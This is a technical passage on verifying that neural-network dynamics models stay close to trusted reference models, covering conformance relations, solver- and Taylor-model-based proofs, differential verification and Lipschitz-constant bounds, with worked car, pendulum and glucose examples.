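The full definition also sets a test duration. If the systems switch between modes, such as the gears of a car, matched samples must come after the same number of switches. Two systems are (τ, ε)-close if their traces are close for every initial condition and every input signal.

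In one experiment, Abbas and colleagues compared two versions of a fuel controller, one with look-up tables and one with polynomials in their place. They fixed τ at 0.01 and searched for throttle signals that drove the outputs apart, raising or lowering ε according to the result. The search found a violation at ε = 0.7175 and none at 0.7183. The violation proves that the two versions are not close at ε = 0.7175, but the search may have missed a violation at 0.7183, so that value isn't a sound bound.

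Conclusions about one system carry over to a (τ, ε)-close system in a weakened form. *Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process* (Rausch and Oehlerking, 2018) gives the example of a velocity that stays above 10 from time 1 to time 3. In a (τ, ε)-close system, the velocity is only guaranteed to stay above 10 − ε from time 1 + τ to time 3 − τ. In *Formal property verification in a conformance testing framework*, Abbas, Mittelmann and Fainekos worked out general rules for rewriting a specification that one system satisfies into a looser one that the other must satisfy.

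The time tolerance has a less obvious cost, which is that it can hide a change in the order of events. Consider two glucose traces sampled every five minutes:

| Minutes | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trace (mg/dL) | 100 | 60 | 140 | 100 |
| Second trace (mg/dL) | 100 | 140 | 60 | 100 |

With τ = 6 minutes, these traces are close for any positive ε, because the two low readings match each other, as do the two high ones. But glucose dips and then rebounds in the first trace, while it spikes and then crashes in the second. *Skorokhod conformance* prevents this matching by allowing events to shift in time only if they keep their order. It uses a single number ε as the tolerance for both time and output, so the result depends on the units chosen for each.

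Abbas and colleagues also stated that setting both tolerances to zero yields hybrid input-output conformance, an older relation from computer science. Mohaqeqi, Mousavi and Taha (2014) proved this in *Conformance Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, but only under several added restrictions. One is that the systems are deterministic, so the same start and inputs always produce the same trace. The older relation also covers nondeterministic systems.

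### Covering one system with another

A trained network and its reference are usually both deterministic, and no trained network reproduces its reference exactly. One remedy is to add an uncertainty set to the network, so that it can produce many traces, and then check whether these include everything the reference does. The simplest version is

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ) + eₖ, with every component of eₖ between −ε and ε.

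Call this the covering model, C, and the system it has to cover the target, S. Here S is M.

Pointwise closeness guarantees that C covers M. If both start at the same state, we can choose eₖ = M(xₖ, uₖ) − f(xₖ, uₖ) at each step, because closeness makes this choice admissible. C then follows M exactly for as long as M's run stays inside D. Conversely, if C can reproduce each individual step that M takes from a point in D, then f is within ε of M throughout D.

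Anything an engineer proves for every trace of C also holds for the target, but what holds for the target may not hold for every trace of C. An engineer whose controller plans with f would put the uncertainty set around f, so that a plan that is safe for every trace of C is also safe for M. Sridhar and colleagues wanted their networks to inherit basic facts from M, which requires putting the uncertainty set around M and making f the target. The facts then carry over only approximately. For example, M predicts that a resting car stays still, but M with an uncertainty set predicts only that the car's state changes by at most ε in one step.

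"Covers" can itself mean several things. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, compare three relations. For a given start and planned input sequence u, let Yₖ(S, u) be the reachable set of outputs at step k. Let Out(S, u) be the set of output traces that S can produce, and let Joint(S, u) be the set of traces that record both states and outputs. From weakest to strongest, the relations are

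- *reachset conformance*: Yₖ(S, u) ⊆ Yₖ(C, u) at every step k,
- *trace conformance*: Out(S, u) ⊆ Out(C, u),
- *simulation conformance*: Joint(S, u) ⊆ Joint(C, u),

in each case for every start and every planned input sequence under which the target can operate.

Trace conformance requires a single run of C to match the target's outputs at every step. Reachset conformance requires only that some run of C match the target's output at each step, and different steps can use different runs.

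### Sequences that no single run can produce

Lützow and colleagues show the difference with a pendulum that hangs at rest. Its state is its angle and angular velocity, and its output is the angle. The only uncertainty is a first-step disturbance that moves the angle to either a or −a.

The model computes the next angle from the current angle and velocity, and the next velocity from the current angle. Since the pendulum started at angle zero, its velocity is still zero after the first step. The angle therefore stays the same in the second step, so the only possible output sequences are (a, a) and (−a, −a).

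The reachable set is {−a, a} at both steps. Taken separately, these sets also allow the sequences (a, −a) and (−a, a), which no run of the pendulum can produce. A target that jumped from a to −a would be reachset-conformant to this model but not trace-conformant. From reachset conformance, an engineer could correctly conclude that the target's angle never exceeds a, but not that it stays on the same side.

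*Reachset Conformance Testing of Hybrid Automata* (Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues, 2016), the original paper on the relation, gives a more extreme example. The target's output is a sine wave between −0.5 and 0.5 that can start at any point in its cycle. The abstract model's output is constant, at any value between −1 and 1. The target is reachset-conformant to the model, although the two have no trace in common.

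Feedback makes the difference more serious. We can show this by adding an artificial third step to the pendulum example, in which the controller shifts the output directly, so that y₃ = y₂ + u. In the covering model y₂ = y₁, and in the target y₂ = −y₁. For any value of u fixed in advance, both systems have the same reachable sets at all three steps. But if the controller measures y₁ and chooses u = −y₁ to bring the output back to zero, the covering model ends at 0 and the target ends at 2a or −2a. A safety conclusion drawn from the covering model then fails for the target, because the controller's input depends on an earlier output and reachset conformance does not preserve the link between outputs at different times.

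This matters in practice because a predictive controller measures and replans at every step. One solution is to include the controller in both systems before comparing their reachable sets. Trace conformance avoids the problem as long as the controller uses only the recorded outputs. For any run of the target under feedback, the covering model can produce the same outputs from the same inputs, so the controller would have computed the same inputs for the model.

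### What carries over, and at what price

| Relation | What carries over to the target | Example for glucose | Recordings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachset | Values that the covering model never reaches | Glucose never falls below 70 mg/dL | Outputs |
| Trace | Also statements about sequences of outputs | After any reading below 70, glucose is back above 70 within 30 minutes | Outputs |
| Simulation | Also statements about states | Active insulin never exceeds 5 U | Outputs and states |

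Reachset conformance carries over statements about time that concern whole reachable sets, such as "An hour from now, every possible glucose value is above 70." The recovery statement in the table does not carry over, because it links a low reading to later readings in the same run.

Simulation conformance requires recordings of the target's state. These are easy to obtain from a simulator whose internal variables can be inspected, but much harder to obtain from a patient, because no sensor measures all the insulin still active in the body. The version that Lützow and colleagues use also requires both systems to have the same kind of state. A network that takes recent glucose readings and insulin doses as input does not have the same kind of state as a physiological simulator, so an engineer could compare their output traces but could not apply this version directly.

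Simulation conformance also depends on which parts of the model include uncertainty. In the pendulum model, the next angle is the current angle plus the time step times the velocity. If the uncertainty set covers only torque and measurement noise, C must follow this rule exactly. A single recorded pair of consecutive states that breaks the rule makes simulation conformance impossible, however large the allowed torque error.

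Any covering model can be made to conform by giving it a large enough uncertainty set of the right kind, but the model may then be useless. If C allows glucose to be anywhere between 40 and 400 mg/dL, a controller can't verify even one dose as safe. This problem, called conservatism, is the usual reason for choosing a weaker relation. Roehm and colleagues introduced reachset conformance partly because trace conformance is hard to achieve and, in their view, preserves more properties than a safety argument needs.

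More recent evidence makes that argument less convincing. Lützow and colleagues fitted uncertainty sets to recorded runs of a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, then tested the resulting models on new runs. Models fitted for reachset conformance reproduced none of the new output traces, while those fitted for trace conformance reproduced 98% for the pendulum and 97% for the quadrotor. Trace conformance made the quadrotor's reachable sets only about 1% larger. Simulation conformance required sets about 1.67 times as large per output dimension for the quadrotor. For these two systems, moving from reachset to trace conformance barely enlarged the reachable sets, though other systems may behave differently.

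### The wider family

The survey *Model Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), by Roehm and others, sorts the many published definitions into five classes: trace conformance, simulation, approximate versions of both, and reachset conformance. Many of these definitions differ mainly in name. Trace conformance, for example, is also called language inclusion, behavioural inclusion and refinement. The three exact relations are equivalent for deterministic systems with a single initial state, so they differ only when a model has some uncertainty. The approximate relations, which include (τ, ε)-closeness, preserve only a loosened version of a property.

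The classical definition of simulation is more flexible than the one Lützow and colleagues use, because it allows the two systems to have different kinds of state, linked by a relation. Whenever a target state and a model state are related, every continuation of the target must have a continuation of the model with equal outputs and with the states still related at every moment. For the glucose network, this would mean finding a relation between the network's recent readings and the simulator's internal variables.

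Classical simulation can also distinguish systems whose output traces are identical. An earlier version of the survey, which Rausch and Oehlerking include in their report, describes two oscillating models whose output swings either up or down in each half-cycle. In the first model, the direction is set when the half-cycle begins. In the second, it is set one half-cycle earlier. Both models can produce the same traces, but the first has states in which both directions are still possible. The second has none, so it cannot simulate the first.

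The relations also differ in how an engineer can check them. To test trace conformance, an engineer only needs to be able to run both systems. The published tests for reachset conformance need equations for the covering model, because software has to compute the model's reachable sets. *Checking and Establishing Reachset Conformance in CORA 2023* (Althoff, 2023) describes how the tool CORA then checks whether every measurement lies inside those sets.

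The survey recommends simulation or approximate simulation for formal proofs, and it found no method for proving trace or reachset conformance directly. Both follow from simulation, but the available methods for proving simulation need equations for both systems and work only for small models. For learned models, an alternative is to prove pointwise closeness. If f is within ε of M throughout D, then f with its uncertainty set simulates M, so all three relations hold for every run of M that stays inside D.

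## How can closeness be proved when the reference equations are known?

Proving pointwise closeness means searching the whole region D for a counterexample (a state and input at which f and M differ by more than ε) and finding none. The 2020 glucose study ran this search as a mixed-integer program, which works when everything except the ReLU switches is linear. But reference equations are seldom linear. The car's drag contains v², a quadrotor's equations contain sines and cosines, and the outflow of a tank depends on the square root of the water level. The search then has to handle the network's switches and the nonlinear terms of M together, and much of the progress since 2020 has come from separating the two.

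### Training and checking in a loop

Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, used one general-purpose solver for both parts. To prove things about M itself, they trained a small ReLU network to imitate it and proved a bound ε on the network's error. A ReLU network divides the state space into flat-sided regions and is linear inside each one, and good tools exist for computing the reachable sets of such piecewise-linear systems. The network plus a disturbance of up to ε, which they call a *neural abstraction*, is a covering model of M, so a safety proof for it also holds for M. In their work both M and the network give the rate of change of the state, so ε limits the error in that rate.

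The procedure is a loop:

1. Sample points from D and train the network to match M at those points.
2. Choose ε, for example slightly above the largest error on the samples.
3. Ask a solver for a point in D where the error exceeds ε.
4. If the solver finds one, add it and some points near it to the training data and go back to step 1. If the solver shows that there is none, stop.

Step 3 used dReal, an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which looks for values that make a logical formula true or shows that none exist. dReal accepts formulas with sines, exponentials and roots, so an engineer can enter the equations of M almost unchanged.

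The solver can be slow because the formula contains every ReLU switch in the network and all the nonlinear terms of M. In the worst case, it faces a separate nonlinear problem for each combination of switches. Abate and colleagues used networks with 10 to 28 neurons. For a jet engine model with two variables, the solver still took 194 of the procedure's 215 seconds, while training took 19.

A follow-up paper, *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate, 2023), extended the approach to six variables with a model of water tanks. Only one of the six appears in a nonlinear term, a square root. Checking a network of 16 neurons still took more than five minutes on average and 27 minutes in the slowest completed run, and three runs hit the half-hour limit. A network that a controller would use can easily have ten times as many neurons.

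### Replacing the equations with straight lines

Mathiesen and colleagues remove the nonlinearity in M before calling a solver. They divide D into boxes and, in each box, replace M with a linear function plus a band wide enough to contain the approximation error.

Write x for the state and input together, and c for the centre of a box. For output component j, the tangent to M at c is

Tⱼ(x) = Mⱼ(c) + ∇Mⱼ(c)·(x − c),

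where ∇Mⱼ(c) lists the slopes of Mⱼ at c in each input direction. The remainder is what the tangent misses, Mⱼ(x) − Tⱼ(x). The method needs two numbers, r_min and r_max, that enclose the remainder at every point of the box. A standard result gives them: if K bounds the curvature of Mⱼ in the box, the remainder is at most ½K times the squared distance from c. The tangent and its band together are a *first-order Taylor model*.

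Mathiesen and colleagues tighten the band by using the shape of each function in the formula. A curve that bends downwards everywhere, such as −v² or √v, never rises above its tangent, so r_max is zero and r_min is at one end of the interval. The method works even for √v on an interval starting at zero, where the slope is infinite, because it uses only the values at the ends and the slope at the centre. They then combine the bands of the individual functions into a band for the whole formula.

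With M replaced, two questions remain for each output. Is there a point x in the box where

- Tⱼ(x) + r_max − fⱼ(x) ≥ ε, so that M might exceed f by ε, or
- fⱼ(x) − Tⱼ(x) − r_min ≥ ε, so that f might exceed M by ε?

Both contain only linear terms and the network, so a standard network verifier can check them. Mathiesen and colleagues use Marabou, which extends the simplex algorithm for linear programs and accepts conditions that link a network's inputs to its outputs. The tangent and the network can therefore share the same x, which keeps the bound tight, as sharing an input did for the two copies in the glucose check.

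What happens next depends on Marabou's answer:

- If neither question has a solution, the box is certified.
- If Marabou returns a point, the program evaluates the real f and the real M there. When they differ by more than ε, the point is a genuine counterexample, and the box stays uncertified.
- When they differ by ε or less, the point came from the width of the band. The program cuts the box in half and tries again with two narrower bands.

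If the band alone is wider than ε, the program cuts the box without calling Marabou at all.

Halving every side of a box shrinks the curvature bound on the remainder to a quarter, but it also turns one box into 2ⁿ boxes when there are n inputs, which is 128 for n = 7. So the program handles each output separately and at first cuts only along inputs that appear in that output's nonlinear terms. Among those, it gives priority to the input along which a small step away from c gives the largest tangent error. An output that is linear in M needs no cuts for the Taylor model. The boxes are independent, so many processors can work on them at once.

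### The car in eight cells

In the car example, M(v, a) = v + 0.1a − 0.001v² and the tolerance to prove is 0.06 m/s. The acceleration a cancels, so only the speed range needs dividing.

Suppose the check starts with four cells, each 7.5 m/s wide. The first has its centre at 3.75 m/s. The tangent there is

T(v, a) = v + 0.1a − 0.0075v + 0.0141,

and M lies below it by at most 0.001 × 3.75² = 0.0141 m/s. In this cell the network is f(v, a) = v + 0.1a − 0.015v, so T − f = 0.0075v + 0.0141. At v = 7.5 this reaches 0.0703, which is above the tolerance, and Marabou could return that speed as a possible counterexample. But the real gap at 7.5 m/s is only 0.05625. The point is spurious, and the program halves the cell. The other three cells fail in the same way.

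That leaves eight cells, each 3.75 m/s wide. In the cell from 3.75 to 7.5 m/s, centred at 5.625 m/s, T − f = 0.00375v + 0.0316. This is at most 0.0598, just under the tolerance of 0.06, so M cannot exceed f by the tolerance there. The other three cells that touch 7.5 or 22.5 m/s have the same maximum, and the remaining four reach only 0.0457. The bound on f − M never rises above zero, because f never exceeds M between 0 and 30 m/s. Sixteen verifier queries have now proved the tolerance for every speed in the range and every acceleration.

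The margin was thin because the tolerance of 0.06 m/s is only 0.00375 m/s above the true worst gap of 0.05625 m/s. The remainder has to fit into that space in any cell with an edge at 7.5 m/s, so such a cell can be at most 3.87 m/s wide. For a tolerance of 0.0563 m/s, it could be at most 0.45 m/s wide. Proving a tolerance closer to the true worst gap therefore takes more cells. The number of cells also depends on the shape of the band. With the general curvature bound, which allows errors of 0.0035 m/s on both sides of the tangent, the four tightest cells would reach 0.0633 m/s and have to be split again.

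The check would also pass with two cells of 15 m/s instead of eight cells, because the tangent at 7.5 m/s happens to be parallel to the network's line and 0.05625 above it. Splitting each of those two cells once would make the bound worse, and further splits would then improve it.

### How far the method reaches

Mathiesen and colleagues tested their method against dReal on networks with three layers of 64 neurons, using one desktop processor and a one-hour time limit.

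| Reference equations | Inputs | Tolerance ε | Taylor models and Marabou | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 0.007 | 0.56 s | 459 s |
| Nonlinear oscillator | 1 | 0.165 | 0.35 s | 235 s |
| Jet engine | 2 | 0.012 | 19 s | Over an hour |
| Steam governor | 3 | 0.06 | 69 s | Over an hour |
| Low-thrust spacecraft | 7 | Not stated | 95 s | Over an hour |

Both methods took 0.02 seconds on a 12-neuron network for the same tank, so the speed advantage appears on larger networks. The tank result is also strict, because the water level's rate of change runs from about −1.7 to 1.2 over the region, and 0.007 is about 0.25% of that range.

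The spacecraft has the most inputs of any system in the comparison, with five states and two controls, but its result is harder to judge because the paper gives no tolerance for it, and a loose tolerance is much easier to prove than a tight one. The same caution applies to the other rows. Mathiesen and colleagues suggest setting ε from the largest error seen in training, which makes a proof likely but doesn't ensure that ε is small enough for a particular controller.

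In another test, the search found errors that an average accuracy figure does not reveal. The network predicts the next 50 states of a trajectory at once. It maps a two-variable starting state into a larger set of coordinates, applies the same matrix there repeatedly, and translates each result back. Its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.045. The method still found 29 counterexamples with a tolerance of 0.1, more than twice that typical error, and it certified 99.03% of the region in under three minutes.

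The 29 failures come from only two starting states, because the program counts each failing output separately and a trajectory that goes wrong at one step usually goes wrong at several. Both starting states lie near a corner of the region, where training data tend to be sparse. One bad point is enough to leave a whole box uncertified, so the uncertified 0.97% is not the share of starting states that fail.

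The map of certified boxes may be more useful for control than the counterexamples. An engineer can use it to keep the controller out of the uncertified boxes, or to allow a larger ε there and a smaller one elsewhere. dReal stops at the first counterexample and certifies nothing, so one small region where the error exceeds ε would have left the engineer without any guarantee.

### When the reference is another network

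Sometimes M is itself a network, as when an engineer trusts a large network but needs a smaller one that fits on the processor of a pump or a drone. Mathiesen and colleagues tried this with the Lorenz system, three equations known for chaotic behaviour. They trained a network with five layers of 1,024 neurons on the system's trajectories, then trained a second, with five layers of 128 neurons and 98.4% fewer parameters, to copy the first.

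The curvature bound doesn't apply to a ReLU network, which has kinks, so the procedure used CROWN instead and was otherwise unchanged. CROWN encloses the network between two linear functions by working backwards from the output and putting straight lines above and below each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative. For a system with only three inputs, a tolerance of 0.6 and a region 60 units wide in each variable, the check took 89 hours and processed 3.5 million boxes. CROWN's bounds on a network this large are probably much looser than a tangent to a short formula, and the program can compensate only by splitting the region into more boxes.

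If the two networks have nearly the same weights, there is a much better way, which its developers call *differential verification*. It tracks the difference between the networks layer by layer, starting from zero at the shared input. Suppose a neuron in the first network receives w·h, where h is the output of an earlier neuron and w is the weight between them, and its counterpart in the second receives w′·h′. The difference is

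w′h′ − wh = w′(h′ − h) + (w′ − w)h.

The first term carries forward the difference from the previous layer, and the second is small when the weights are close. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the bound can stay small throughout, even where the neurons take large values.

*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a tiny network and a copy whose weights are rounded to whole numbers. One neuron computes 1.9(x₁ − x₂) before its ReLU, and its counterpart in the copy computes 2(x₁ − x₂), where both inputs lie between −2 and 2. After the ReLU, the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 7.6 and the second's between 0 and 8, so subtracting the two ranges gives a difference anywhere from −7.6 to 8. Subtracting the formulas instead gives a difference before the ReLU of 0.1(x₁ − x₂), which is at most 0.4 in size.

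For the output of the whole example, the bounds shrink as follows:

| Method | Bounds on the difference |
|---|---|
| Bound each network, then subtract | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| Track the difference layer by layer | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| Also use sloping bounds at each ReLU | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| Also name some of the differences | −1.65 to 1.18 |

The last two rows show what NeuroDiff added to an earlier tool, ReluDiff. When a ReLU could be either on or off, ReluDiff often replaced the difference with two fixed numbers, which discarded its dependence on the inputs. NeuroDiff uses sloping bounds, which keep part of that dependence. It also gives some early differences their own symbols, so that when the same uncertainty reaches the output along two paths, it can partly cancel.

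Paulsen and colleagues applied NeuroDiff to 45 networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions, comparing each with a copy stored at half the numerical precision. The networks output scores between −0.5 and 0.5. On the input region used for all 45, NeuroDiff proved that the two versions' scores stay within 0.01 of each other for 41 networks, while an improved version of ReluDiff proved this for 15.

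A newer tool, VeryDiff, represents the possible differences as zonotopes, shapes given by a centre plus a sum of terms that each vary between fixed limits. The networks and their difference share some of these terms, which again lets errors cancel. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, tested it on collision-avoidance networks pruned by removing some of their weights. VeryDiff proved closeness in 150 cases. The leading general-purpose verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved 121 and was typically 15 times slower on the cases both solved. On networks that read handwritten digits, however, α,β-CROWN found 110 counterexamples and VeryDiff found 62, so an engineer who suspects the closeness claim is false may do better with the general tool.

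The advantage depends on the two networks having similar weights. NeuroDiff assumes that both networks have the same layout, VeryDiff needs the same number of layers, and Teuber and colleagues warn that the speedup can shrink as the weights become less similar. These methods therefore suit comparing a network with a rounded, pruned or briefly retrained copy of itself. They would probably help little with the Lorenz pair, because the small network learned its weights from scratch and its neurons have no counterparts in the large one. They also don't help when the reference is a set of equations, which has no layers to compare.

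The method could still help with laws such as the one about insulin. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) extends it from comparing two networks to comparing one network at two different inputs. In the paper's introductory example, two identical copies of a network receive the same input. Tracking the difference between the copies gives exactly zero, while bounding each copy separately leaves a gap. The two-copy insulin check has nearly this form.

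### References that are differential equations

Many trusted models give only a rate of change, dx/dt, whereas a controller's network often predicts the state one time step later. Comparing them requires solving the equation over that step. Mathiesen and colleagues could write the solution for the trajectory predictor as a formula, but most nonlinear equations have no such formula. One option is to train the network to output the rate, as Abate and colleagues did, and leave the time-stepping to other software. The other is to prove something about the solution without a formula for it.

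Several papers from 2026 work on proving closeness for *physics-informed neural networks*, which represent the solution as a function of time or space. Training reduces the *residual*, the amount by which the network fails to satisfy the equation. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) gives an example in which the root-mean-square residual was about 0.019 at the 50 training points. A program then cut the domain into 10,000 pieces and bounded the residual on each with interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers. This guaranteed that the residual was no larger than 0.077 anywhere in the domain, about four times the root-mean-square value at the training points.

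A small residual does not by itself guarantee a small error in the solution. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) bounds the solution error by combining theoretical estimates with verified bounds on the residual and on the initial and boundary errors.

Tanaka and Yatabe (2026), in *Learn and Verify*, prove closeness more directly by trapping the true solution between two curves. For the equation du/dt = g(t, u) with starting value u(0) = a, a lower curve stays at or below the solution if it starts at or below a and its slope never exceeds g evaluated along the curve. An upper curve works the same way with the inequalities reversed. They train one network to approximate the solution and two more to supply the distances from that approximation to the curves. These distances cannot exceed a tolerance the user sets beforehand. Interval arithmetic then checks both slope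 conditions over the whole time span, subdividing the span wherever a check fails. It rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the computer's rounding errors cannot invalidate the proof.

This method gives a proof for one equation and one starting value. A controller needs a proof for every state and input in D, so the method does not replace the division into boxes. It does show how to handle a reference equation with no known explicit solution.

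Another option is to check each answer as the network produces it. *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (2026) does this for networks that predict electric fields from a material's properties. Using the fields that one network predicted, the checker certified the impedance, a single number, to within 0.00002 inside the training range. The same network also predicted the impedance directly, with errors of less than 1% inside that range, and the checker refuted this prediction at every test point. A controller could in principle check only the trajectory it is about to follow, provided that the check finishes before the next action is due.

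These checks may not have to be as slow as the 89-hour run. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) also combine Taylor models with CROWN, in a form that runs on graphics processors. They keep the Taylor models to a fixed, nearly linear shape so that the processor can handle many at once. Their tool computes reachable sets for systems with up to 72 dimensions, fast enough to use while a robot is planning. But it follows a small set of states along a planned path, which is much easier than covering a whole region, and it does not compare the learned model with a reference.

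All these proofs also rely on the software that produces them. *TorchLean* (2026) addresses this by stating such results as theorems in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. One of its theorems is that if sound ranges for a network and its derivatives imply a small residual, the residual is that small throughout the domain.

### What the method excludes

Mathiesen and colleagues point out that their procedure doesn't strictly need the equations of M, only linear functions that lie above and below M in each box. Tangents give these bounds for a formula, and CROWN gives them for a network. The simple references that Sridhar and colleagues used would all qualify, since they are short formulas with smooth terms, but the driving and physics simulators that produced their training data are large programs with no known formula to expand.

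Contact makes closeness hard to prove even when the equations are known. Suppose a ball hits the floor at 2 m/s and bounces up at 1.6 m/s. Two almost identical starting states can lead to next velocities of +1.6 and −2 m/s, depending on whether the impact falls just before or just after the end of a time step. A ReLU network is continuous, so somewhere near the boundary between these states it must be wrong by at least half of the 3.6 m/s difference. No method can therefore prove pointwise closeness there with a tolerance below 1.8 m/s. The engineer can exclude the boundary from D or switch to a definition of closeness that allows a tolerance in time. Some simulators avoid the jump in velocity by treating the floor as a very stiff spring, but the stiffness causes strong curvature, so the proof needs many small boxes.

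Lookup tables are less of a problem if the engineer can read them. A table with one input is usually a straight line between neighbouring entries, so it is enough to place the box edges at the entries.

The equations are not accessible when the code is closed. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) considers a car's hydraulic brake unit that engineers can observe only through the pressures they request and measure. A network with 16 hidden neurons learns to predict the next pressure from the last ten requested and last ten measured pressures. Without equations to check the network against, the engineers add uncertainty to the model until its reachable sets enclose every recorded run. This does not guarantee that the sets will enclose unrecorded braking manoeuvres.

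A closed simulator is more useful than a set of recordings because an engineer can run it at any state and input. But each run gives the value of M at only one point, so a bound that holds between points requires separate knowledge of how fast M can change.

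## What do Lipschitz constants add when the simulator can only be run?

A Lipschitz constant limits how much the gap between the network and the simulator can change between tested points, so an engineer can use a finite set of runs to bound the gap over the whole region. The bound is sound only if the constant is guaranteed not to be too small. Several methods provide that guarantee for a network, but no number of runs can provide it for a simulator.

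### From samples to a whole region

Write x for the state and input together, let e(x) = f(x) − M(x), and let L be a Lipschitz constant of e. For any x in the region D, let xᵢ be the nearest sampled point. The gap at x is the gap at xᵢ plus whatever change occurs between the two points, so

‖e(x)‖ ≤ ‖e(xᵢ)‖ + L‖x − xᵢ‖.

The distance ‖x − xᵢ‖ is at most the covering radius r, the greatest distance from any point of D to the nearest sample. Everywhere in D, therefore,

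‖f(x) − M(x)‖ ≤ (largest sampled gap) + L·r.

Suppose someone runs both car models at every whole speed from 0 to 30 m/s. The covering radius is 0.5 m/s, and the largest sampled gap is 0.056 m/s, at 7, 8, 22 and 23 m/s. The slope of the gap stays between −0.015 and 0.015, so L is 0.015 and the bound is 0.056 + 0.015 × 0.5 = 0.0635 m/s. The true largest gap is 0.05625 m/s. Sampling every 0.5 m/s lowers the bound to 0.06 m/s, the tolerance that the verifier proved from the equations in sixteen queries.

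The value 0.015 comes from the formulas for both models, which an engineer with a closed simulator doesn't have. Separate constants for f and M are often easier to find, and their sum is never less than the constant of the difference between f and M. In the car example, the constants with respect to speed are 0.985 for f and 1 for M. Their sum, 1.985, gives a bound of about 1.05 m/s, almost nineteen times the true worst gap. Proving the 0.06 tolerance with this constant would take samples at about 7,900 speeds instead of 61. The engineer would also have to sample accelerations, because separate constants don't show that the acceleration cancels.

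The sum is this loose because each model mostly copies the current speed into the next one. Both outputs rise by almost 1 m/s for each extra 1 m/s of speed. Adding the constants counts this shared rise twice, although it cancels in f − M. Comparing the predicted changes in speed, f − v and M − v, removes most of this looseness. Their difference is still f − M, but their constants are only 0.045 and 0.06, which gives a bound of about 0.11 m/s.

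In general, no method that uses only the samples and L can guarantee a margin smaller than L·r. Even if every sampled gap is zero, the gap could still grow at rate L with distance from the nearest sample, reaching L·r at the point farthest from any sample.

### Constants for the network

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews methods for estimating a neural network's Lipschitz constant. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so most methods compute an upper bound instead.

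The upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant that takes the least compute is the product of the spectral norms of its layers' weight matrices. The bound is sound because a weight matrix stretches the distance between two inputs by at most its spectral norm (its largest singular value), and a ReLU never stretches a distance. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls it the "trivial bound". It is loose because it assumes that the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Luo and colleagues quote an estimate that, for wide networks with k layers in which these directions are random and independent, the constant would be smaller than the product by a factor of about π^(k−1), or nearly a hundred for five layers. Training makes the directions depend on each other, so the factor for a real network can differ a lot.

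Semidefinite programs give much tighter bounds. When a ReLU's input changes by a, its output changes by some b between 0 and a, so b(a − b) is never negative. The method multiplies each neuron's inequality by a non-negative weight, adds the results, and searches for the weights that give the smallest provable L for the whole network. This search is a convex problem, which standard solvers handle well at moderate sizes.

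At a fixed acceleration, the car network needs two neurons, max(0, v) and max(0, v − 15), with input weights of 1 and output weights of 0.985 and −0.03. The norm product bounds its Lipschitz constant at 1.39, while the semidefinite program gives the exact constant, 0.985.

The original theorem behind this method also allowed weights that link pairs of neurons, and later work found counterexamples to that version. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) avoids the problem by using one weight per neuron, as described above.

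The other limitation is that these programs typically grow with the total number of neurons. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, a study of control loops that contain networks, and their own conditions depend only on the widths of the last two layers. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) also breaks the problem into smaller parts and allows different slope limits for each neuron. These separate limits help when D is small, because a neuron that stays on throughout D has a slope of exactly 1, and one that stays off has a slope of 0.

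For ReLU networks, a mixed-integer program like the one in the glucose study can compute the exact Lipschitz constant over a bounded region, including for the maximum norm, but this can take exponential time.

Another approach fixes the network's Lipschitz constant before training. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2024), in *Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks*, compute each layer's weights from unconstrained parameters with a formula that always gives the layer a constant of 1. Ordinary gradient descent can then train these parameters, and a final scaling sets the constant of the whole network. Pauli, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LipKernel*, do the same for convolutional networks.

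Wei and colleagues compared their networks with ordinary ones on three simulated systems. One was a two-variable linear system, where the networks predicted the rate of change of the state:

| Network | Bound on its constant | Mean squared test error | Bound on the worst error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.9 | 0.00541 | 2.79 |
| Constant fixed by design | 2.01 | 0.00540 | 0.64 |

The two networks are equally accurate, but the provable error bound is more than four times smaller for the network with a fixed Lipschitz constant. Even that smaller bound, 0.64, is almost nine times the typical test error of 0.073, partly because the bound adds the network's constant to the system's. If the fixed constant is much smaller than the system's, the network can't match the system's behavior.

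### Constants for the simulator

These methods all need access to the simulator's internals. Runs at two points give a slope, which is the difference in output divided by the distance between the inputs, and the largest slope over many pairs is an estimate of the Lipschitz constant. No sampled slope can exceed the true constant, so the estimate may be too low but never too high. In the car example, the gap's steepest slope between whole speeds is 0.014, slightly below the true 0.015.

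According to *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026), a lower confidence bound on the Lipschitz constant is possible, but nobody can estimate an upper bound without sampling every point, because the constant is a maximum over the whole region. For example, if a closed car simulator had a wrong lookup-table entry that affected only speeds between 22.2 and 22.4 m/s, runs at whole-number speeds would not reveal the error.

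The usual remedy is to extrapolate from the largest slopes, with a method that Wood and Zhang published in 1996. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) applies it to recorded transitions:

1. Draw n random pairs of transitions and keep the largest slope among them.
2. Repeat this m times to get m largest slopes.
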